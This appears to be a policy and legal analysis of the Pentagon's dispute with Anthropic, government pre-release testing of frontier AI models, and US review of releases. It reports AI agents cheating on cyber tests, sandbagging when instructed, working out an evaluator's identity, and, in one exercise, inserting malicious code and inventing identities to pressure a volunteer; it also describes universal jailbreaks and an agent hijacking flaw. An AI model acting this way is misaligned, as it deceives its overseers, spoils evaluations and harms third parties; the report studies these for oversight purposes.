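The government starts from the premise that a supplier able to restrict a product can disrupt the operations that depend on it. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael went further in his memo, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

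Anthropic says it cannot do what the memo claims, because once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and by the summer it had dropped the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

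Katsas's worry is harder to dismiss, because a model trained to refuse certain requests can refuse one at a bad moment even if no one at the company does anything. Tests would catch common refusals more easily than rare ones. But the best-documented refusals are weak evidence about military use, because they happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. Any language model can also refuse or fail unexpectedly, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than other models of its kind, which left only the Pentagon's distrust of the company to set Anthropic apart.

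The parties hardly dispute the next premise, that a disrupted operation endangers national security, but they disagree about whether the danger was serious enough to justify an exclusion. The government's own conduct weakens its case. Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cyber abilities, and press reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. The government can fairly respond that a tool may be acceptable for finding software flaws but not for running a battle, and that replacing any supplier takes months. That response would justify removing Claude from combat systems, but not from a housing regulator.

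The Pentagon's lawyers argued that refusing to buy Claude would not have been enough, because it would have remained inside products that contractors sell to the military. This is the best argument for going further, since a buyer that distrusts a component has reason to keep it out of the finished product. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo, and that ordinary purchasing rules already offer ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

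Finally, the government has to show that the statute covers the risk. Its case under section 3252 looks weak, since a supplier that announces its limits and offers to leave hardly resembles a saboteur. Its case is stronger under the 2018 Act. But Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what counts as a risk. If refusing a contract term is enough to count as one, the secretary can turn almost any failed negotiation over software into a security finding.

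### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's constitutional case depends on its statements being protected speech. The government replied that the dispute involved only a refusal to sign, not speech. Lin had the stronger argument on this point. A company can refuse a contract term without speaking publicly, but Amodei also published a long essay in January about AI in surveillance and weapons and gave a newspaper interview on the subject in February. How the government should use frontier AI is a public question even when it arises from a contract.

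Anthropic also has to show that the speech led to the penalties. The posts, Michael's memo and the timing support this, since the penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal. But Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before that refusal, and he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. An official who mainly wanted to silence a critic would have had little reason to make that offer. However, Amodei's essay and interview came before the threat. The government also told Lin that it would have worried about tampering regardless of the contract's terms, which makes Hegseth's offer harder to explain.

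The measures seem to have had different motives. The lost contract term can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why Trump ordered civilian agencies to stop using it or why Hegseth told contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Retaliation is the more convincing explanation for those broader measures.

Anthropic argues that due process required the government to hear it before acting. The government replies that Anthropic could seek reconsideration afterwards. An earlier hearing could have helped, because the main fear in Michael's memo was that Anthropic had remote access to Claude, and the company could have explained within days that it did not. An emergency might justify skipping a hearing, but the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove the product. In August the D.C. Circuit itself had faulted the Pentagon for labelling the Chinese manufacturer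 Hesai a military company without first letting it respond. The government's best answer is that the 2018 Act expressly allows an urgent exclusion with a hearing afterwards.

### How much leverage

The contract gave the Pentagon very little leverage over Anthropic, which could afford to lose it. It was worth at most $100 million a year on average. In September 2025, Anthropic said its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had passed $5 billion in August, so the contract was equal to at most 2 per cent of revenue. By February 2026 the company put its annualised revenue at $14 billion, which lowered that maximum to about 0.7 per cent.

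Barring others was a much bigger threat. An Anthropic executive estimated in a court declaration that the full set of measures would cut the company's revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's ceiling. The estimate comes from the company that was suing, but the government did not rebut it. The government pointed to Anthropic's growth in the spring, which Lin discounted because her order had already frozen most of the measures. That growth does suggest that Anthropic could survive its exclusion from Pentagon systems, which stayed in force.

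Some customers left or considered leaving even where no ban applied to them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and that one partner had replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. After the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers, advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. For a contractor that depends on military orders, this may be cheaper than working out exactly where the exclusion ends. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may also become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

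### What rivals accepted

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Axios reported that week that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The contract wording OpenAI published allows use for all lawful purposes. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

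OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused, while keeping, on paper, similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its cloud safeguards would also give it more technical control over a model in military use than Anthropic had over Claude. If a supplier is dangerous because it can restrict its model, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried the Pentagon more than Anthropic's.

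## How government evaluators test a model before release

Government specialists test a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before general release to learn what harm anyone with access could do. This purpose is broader than that of the Pentagon's tests, which check whether each new version of a model suits military work. UK AISI does pre-deployment testing in Britain, and CAISSI does it in the United States, though it was still publishing its results as CAISI in August 2026.

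Developers run their own tests, usually with more time and better access than any outsider, but they have a product to sell and they choose which results to publish. An auditor checks whether a company meets a standard or keeps its promises, which may not involve testing the model. An approval is a legal decision that a product may go on sale. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can give or refuse one, so a developer may legally release a model even if it has performed worryingly well in hacking tests.

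### From agreement to retest

A test starts with an agreement between the evaluator and the developer. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced that the institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Later that year the US institute tested OpenAI's o1 jointly with its British counterpart and published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

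These agreements are voluntary, so a developer can refuse to let governments test a model. After the US export order of June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it would work more closely with the US government on pre-release testing. But in September it declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

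The two sides also have to settle how deeply the testers may look.

| Level of access | What the testers get | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The product as customers see it | Whether an outsider can misuse it |
| Safeguards removed | A version without some or all of its refusals and filters | The most the model can do |
| Internal records | Safeguard designs, content rules, and the scores or reasoning of monitoring systems | Why a safeguard fails, and where else it might |
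| Weights | The model itself, to run on hardware they control | What others could do after retraining it |

Anthropic's summer releases, which offer one model in two forms, illustrate the first two levels. Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a few trusted partners. Testing Fable 5 shows how well the safeguards hold, and testing Mythos 5 shows what an attacker would gain by getting past them.

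Next, the evaluators need a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route, and with what skills. In one of UK AISI's cyber tests, the imagined attacker already has a way into the network of a company with weak defences. In biology, one worry is that a person without scientific training could get expert help from a model. A hacking exercise would not test for the biology risk, so each threat model needs its own tasks.

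UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes the main kinds of test. The simplest are question sets that a computer can mark. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must break into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out many steps in the right order. Evaluators also run experiments with people. In one, non-experts tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. The 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) was 2.8 to 7.9.

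A model's test score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. UK AISI gave its private science questions to people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored about 60 per cent higher than these experts in biology, which implies a score of roughly 61 per cent. The comparison is less precise for long cyber tasks, because UK AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long a person would need.

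The testers then report privately to the developer, which fixes what it can, and the testers try again. UK AISI and OpenAI repeated this cycle from May to August 2025, with meetings about once a week. The public eventually reads a shorter account. UK AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks so that nobody can use them as instructions.

### Faults that developers fixed in 2025

The best evidence that government testing changes products comes from two company posts of September 2025. In one, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic described tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters meant to detect attempts to jailbreak Claude. CAISI and AISI examined several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment and kept testing afterwards. Anthropic gave them models at every level of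 protection, from none to full, along with internal documents and the filters' live scores.

The testers found several universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, but it judged one too deep to patch and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. The post does not date each repair, so it is unclear how many came before a release and how many after.

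OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws only when it attacked the released version. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but with more work it found a way around those protections that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but customers were already using the product.

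UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports while the company was preparing to release ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. In response, OpenAI changed its product settings, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. The work began about two months before the first launch, so some of these changes very probably came before release. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and its attempts set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

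Both posts come from companies with an interest in looking responsible. CAISI confirmed that its work had led to "concrete security improvements", but it is hardly neutral because it took part in the work. OpenAI also switched off its account bans for the testers and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models. Outside attackers would not have these advantages, so some of the flaws would have been much harder for them to find.

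### Two years of tests in Britain

By late 2025 UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems and found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak to one leading model. Another model, released six months later, took an expert more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both attacks sought help with biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse.

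Seven hours is a large improvement on 10 minutes, but still less than one working day. The two times come from different models, so comparing them does not measure how much testing improved either one. AISI combines results from many developers and leaves most models unnamed, so readers cannot trace a particular finding to a particular fix made before release. AISI credits the progress to extra layers of safeguards that several companies added.

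More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. UK AISI concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

Models' abilities rose quickly. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 the best models then available succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time. On selected tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in about two years, although the tests were simpler than the same tasks would be in practice.

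### Claude Mythos and later models

UK AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

The institute also used a range, "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill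 with industrial systems.

The test networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it considered the model too powerful. UK AISI does not report that its tests influenced that decision or led Anthropic to change the model.

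The record of repairs is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security vendor that analysed the model's system card (the developer's published account of its tests and safeguards). OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, applies a fix and retests. The fixes probably made the model harder to misuse, but UK AISI still found a jailbreak in the last round, so there were very likely more to find.

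### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has also evaluated models from Chinese developers, several of which publish their weights. Most of these evaluations came after release, too late for developers to fix faults beforehand, but they inform officials and potential users. In its first study of DeepSeek's models, CAISI found that they trailed American models in performance, cost and security. It later judged Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American models.

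CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, using its own cloud hardware. It chose the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones that made the model look bad. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek had reported results level with those of models only two months old.

The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek scored 90 per cent and Claude scored 91. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek scored 44 and Claude scored 60. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, and they can choose which scores to advertise. But PortBench also tests a different skill, so the larger gap does not prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions.

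UK AISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only on cyber tasks, and found a smaller lag. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Estimates of how many months a model is behind are therefore rough and depend on the subject tested.

The evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closest to a test before release. The company opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published their joint findings on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished it once in 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The evaluators also gave the model 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw in browser software into a working attack.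 Kimi K3 never achieved full control, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The evaluators reported no change by Moonshot, and neither government had the power to require one. The evaluators' warning still helped defenders, who learned before the weights were due for release that a model anyone could soon download might take over a weakly protected network.

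### What 300 clean attempts prove

If testers send a model 300 requests that its safeguards should block, and the safeguards block them all, the true failure rate may still be about 1 per cent. If each request has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that all 300 are blocked is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

According to the statistical rule of three, if a model completes *n* attempts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. After 300 attempts without a failure, that upper limit is about 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures for a service that receives a million risky requests. The real number might be far lower. To bring the upper limit down to one failure in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts without a failure.

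By the same arithmetic, Kimi K3's score of 0 out of 41 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent on similar tasks. The model is clearly weaker than rivals that succeed on about half the tasks, but the test does not show that it can never produce a full attack.

The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those the service will face. Attackers break both assumptions because they search for whatever works and then reuse it. A single universal jailbreak can raise the failure rate from almost zero to almost 100 per cent for everyone who knows it. For this risk, the number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a better measure than the share of requests that get through. Automated searches can also help, because they try far more attacks than people could. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours for such a search on GPT-5.6.

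### Too little time, and models that change

Deep faults take time to find, as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent showed. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from AISI, warns that faster releases may leave outside evaluators too little time to check their results properly. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements also limited evaluators to some of their cyber tests, and CAISI had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark.

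Test results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. UK AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt on the ranges, and its results were still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could expect better results from the same model. UK AISI has responded by studying how results change with higher limits and releasing a tool that concentrates computing on the tests whose results are least certain.

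A test can also become too easy to separate the leading models, because they all get nearly full marks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." UK AISI plans ranges with active defenders and live monitoring, which should be harder and closer to real networks. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House completed a separate framework of voluntary cyber tests by August 2026.

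Developers may also keep changing a model after the test. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after its first results. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three successes earlier, and Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone could easily explain the rise on The Last Ones. Completing Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress.

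Test results go out of date quickly. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the newest models then exceeded that rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Evaluators therefore keep testing models after release. Their 2024 and 2025 agreements allowed this, but it depends on the developer continuing to cooperate.

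An unchanged model can gain abilities when someone gives it better tools. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model, including its instructions and its access to tools. The model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the improved version needed about 13 per cent as many tokens as a basic one to reach the same level. Evaluators try to anticipate this by building good tools before they measure a model, but thousands of outside developers will keep looking for better ones after the test ends. UK AISI accepts that its figures may understate what models can do.

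### Models that recognise a test, or cheat on one

A model that can tell a test from real use might hide what it can do by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI confirmed that some models can sandbag when told to, subtly enough to escape notice. As of its December 2025 report, it had not found any model sandbagging without being told to.

That is reassuring only to the extent that the detection methods work. One method checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It worked well on small models, but it was less accurate when UK AISI tried it on a larger model with a more complicated task. Models may also find out who is testing them. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent inside a closed test environment worked out, despite precautions, the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff.

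Cheating distorts results in the other direction, since a model that takes a forbidden shortcut may look more capable than it is. In 2026, UK AISI found that all five models it studied on its cyber tasks sometimes tried to cheat. The rates ran from 7.8 per cent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum figures, because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating. Questioning the models did not help much, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

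AISI replies that its staff read the records of every capability test it publishes, and that it knows of no model that got a published score by cheating. This check is useful, but reviewers could miss well-hidden cheating. Reading the records also takes time, which evaluators may not have before a launch.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations during a UK AISI cyber exercise. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to pressure the volunteer who ran it. A person spotted the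 code and rejected it.

UK AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. It contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents. A faulty task description made some runs look impossible to solve by permitted means. This explains only part of the behaviour, because an agent also broke the limits in runs where it had the instructions it needed. UK AISI could not establish whether the agents thought they were still inside an exercise.

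The institute has since promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Restricting internet access may make a test underestimate real attackers, who can use the whole internet. Simulations partly avoid this problem without endangering anyone outside the test, though a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently in real use. In September, UK AISI reported that in simulated settings OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models had.

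### No comparison group

Nobody knows how much harm pre-deployment testing has prevented. A controlled trial, like those used in medicine, would require releasing two copies of a frontier model, one tested by a government and one untested, and comparing the harm they cause. No developer has run such a trial, and doing so would be reckless.

Evaluators can cite the flaws they found and the increasing effort they needed to break the same product after repairs. This is good evidence that safeguards improved during the testing. It is weaker evidence that government testing caused the whole improvement, since OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. The evidence that the testing reduced harm is weaker still, because attackers might never have tried to exploit some of the flaws.

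Simply comparing tested and untested models would not show whether government testing makes models safer. The developers that invite government testers may also be the ones that spend most on safeguards, so any difference might be due to those safeguards rather than the testing. Tracking individual flaws would be more informative. When testers find a weakness that several companies' models share, they could record how soon criminals exploit it in products whose makers have not yet fixed it.

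## Review before release in the United States

Until June 2026, the US government tested unreleased models under agreements between CAISI and individual developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, involved the security agencies and offered them a role in deciding who gets a powerful model first. The order selects models only by their cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

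### What the order says

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design the review. It put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted.

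The review begins with classified benchmarks of a model's advanced cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. The developer and the government then jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that may use the model before the public does, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

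The order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners can then have exclusive access, so a developer that follows every step could wait much longer than a month before releasing the model to everyone.

The order lacks most of what a licensing law would contain. It sets no safety standard that a model must meet and no criteria for accepting or rejecting a partner. Testers who find a serious fault can tell the developer, but the order gives them no power to demand a repair. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to identify the risks.

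Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as their authority to require a licence, but the clause does not stop them from using powers that Congress has granted in other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

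### GPT-5.6: a launch before the framework

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 in late June, before the framework existed. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. According to its source, officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted assurance that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

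Altman told staff the same day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's public wording was softer. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 June, describes the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests the government was notified of the customers rather than given a veto over them. OpenAI executives described an arrangement between the two in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, saying that the company sends officials a list of customers and gets feedback on it. They said they could not share details of how the White House decides.

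The preview began on 26 June. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. Late on 7 July, the company announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

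### The August framework and GPT-6 Astra

Officials had finished the framework by 3 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day they presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. The White House has not published the text, so outsiders rely on what people briefed on the meetings told reporters.

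Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered frontier model must be closed, meaning that its developer keeps the weights, and must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, restricts which employees can use it and logs who does. Officials from several agencies take part, with no single office in charge. *Scoop* also reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Officials learn more about what the public will get by testing a nearly finished model, but developers then have less time to fix a fundamental flaw.

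Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so the case for testing before release is strongest for the models the framework leaves out. The administration may have judged that the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones, or that review would slow American open models but not Chinese ones. Neither reason would justify exempting a future open model with dangerous cyber abilities.

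OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is the clearest example of a model reviewed after the framework was finished. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed the administration's review and called it a "productive process". He said the process was voluntary, but "we of course did it." In June he had told staff that government-limited access was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach.

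OpenAI also released Astra in stages. The model went first to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, and the company planned to open it to paying customers and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a smaller group of testers. It described these limits as its own safety decisions and did not say that officials had approved the users.

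Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found flaws in Chromium and Firefox but never produced a complete working attack on its own. Astra produced one against a hardened browser and became the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber ability. Yet the government is known to have asked for a restricted launch only for GPT-5.6. The most likely explanation is that by September OpenAI was already restricting the riskiest functions, so officials had less to ask for.

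### Can a company refuse?

A review is voluntary if a company can refuse it without penalty. A penalty is anything the government does to a company because of the refusal, even if officials give another reason. Missing out on a benefit of the review itself, such as advice about a model's faults, is not a penalty. Penalties that a company reasonably expects also count, because a threat can pressure the company to accept a review even if the government never carries it out.

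The text of the order passes this test easily. It places no duty on developers and provides no punishment for staying away.

The GPT-5.6 request is a much more doubtful case. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary. The company had been discussing the release with officials since before the export order against Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. But OpenAI plainly disliked the restriction, and it wrote that it accepted because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That explanation suggests OpenAI did not believe it could open the model to everyone that day without consequences. It probably expected that refusing would bring a longer delay or something worse.

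No American developer is known to have refused a review since the order, so nobody knows how the government would respond to a refusal. In Britain, by contrast, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

Choosing partners is the part of the process closest to compulsion. Under the order, the developer and the government "collaborate" on the choice, with no rule for who decides if they disagree. In June, OpenAI could have served a customer over officials' objections, but it would have run the same risk as if it had ignored the original request. A security company that officials kept off the list could not use the model and had received no government decision that it could challenge.

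### The argument that this is licensing

Critics from different political camps argue that the administration has in effect created a licence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the fullest version of the argument. It says the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. It argues that no single step creates a licence, but that together the steps have the same effect because every developer has seen what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic.

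That last link is weaker than the article suggests. The Commerce Department acted after researchers reported a possible jailbreak, according to Quartz (2026), and not because Anthropic had refused a review. The order therefore showed developers how much power the government had, but not that officials would use it to punish a refusal.

The arrangement may even be worse for a company than an ordinary licence. An applicant for a licence can usually read the conditions, meet them and appeal against a refusal. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), nobody, including officials, knew in June what a developer had to do to have a broad release accepted. This complaint seems fair for GPT-5.6. If reports of the August framework are accurate, it gives companies more detail about the procedure but still little about the standard for release.

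Vague standards also leave room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress suggests that officials could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while a competitor with ties to the president's family launches. It cites no case of either happening, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, nothing in the order would prevent such a choice, and a rejected partner would struggle to prove that favouritism was the reason.

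The White House's reply that companies decide is legally correct and has some support in practice. Altman had hoped to release GPT-5.6 a "couple of weeks" after the preview, and he did. In August, the worry was that companies that had not seen the framework might not opt in, but under a true licensing regime they would have had to comply anyway. Just Security also points out that companies often accept voluntary regulation out of self-interest. A developer may welcome early warning of officials' concerns, or want to tell customers that the government has examined its model.

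On balance, the GPT-5.6 preview worked like a temporary licence for one product, while the August framework is closer to a voluntary scheme that companies are afraid to leave. The framework will be tested when a company first refuses to comply. If the government responds with an export order and cannot identify a specific danger, the critics will have been right.

### Pressure and the First Amendment

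American courts have long recognised that officials can coerce people without issuing an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It asked for their cooperation, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and had police officers visit to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the books. The state argued that the commission only gave advice, and the distributor could legally have ignored it. But the Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly ignore a veiled threat of prosecution.

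The court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views, and had offered one insurer leniency on unrelated violations in return. The justices unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. They held that officials may criticise and persuade, but may not threaten adverse action to punish or suppress speech. To tell persuasion from threats, lower courts look at the official's wording, whether the official has power over the recipient and mentioned consequences, and whether the recipient took the message as a threat.

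For GPT-5.6, these factors conflict. The Commerce Department clearly had power over OpenAI and had just used it against a competitor. OpenAI's talk of a "path" to release suggests it felt pressure. But the White House made a request, and the public accounts do not quote any official threatening consequences. A court would probably want to see the private messages before deciding.
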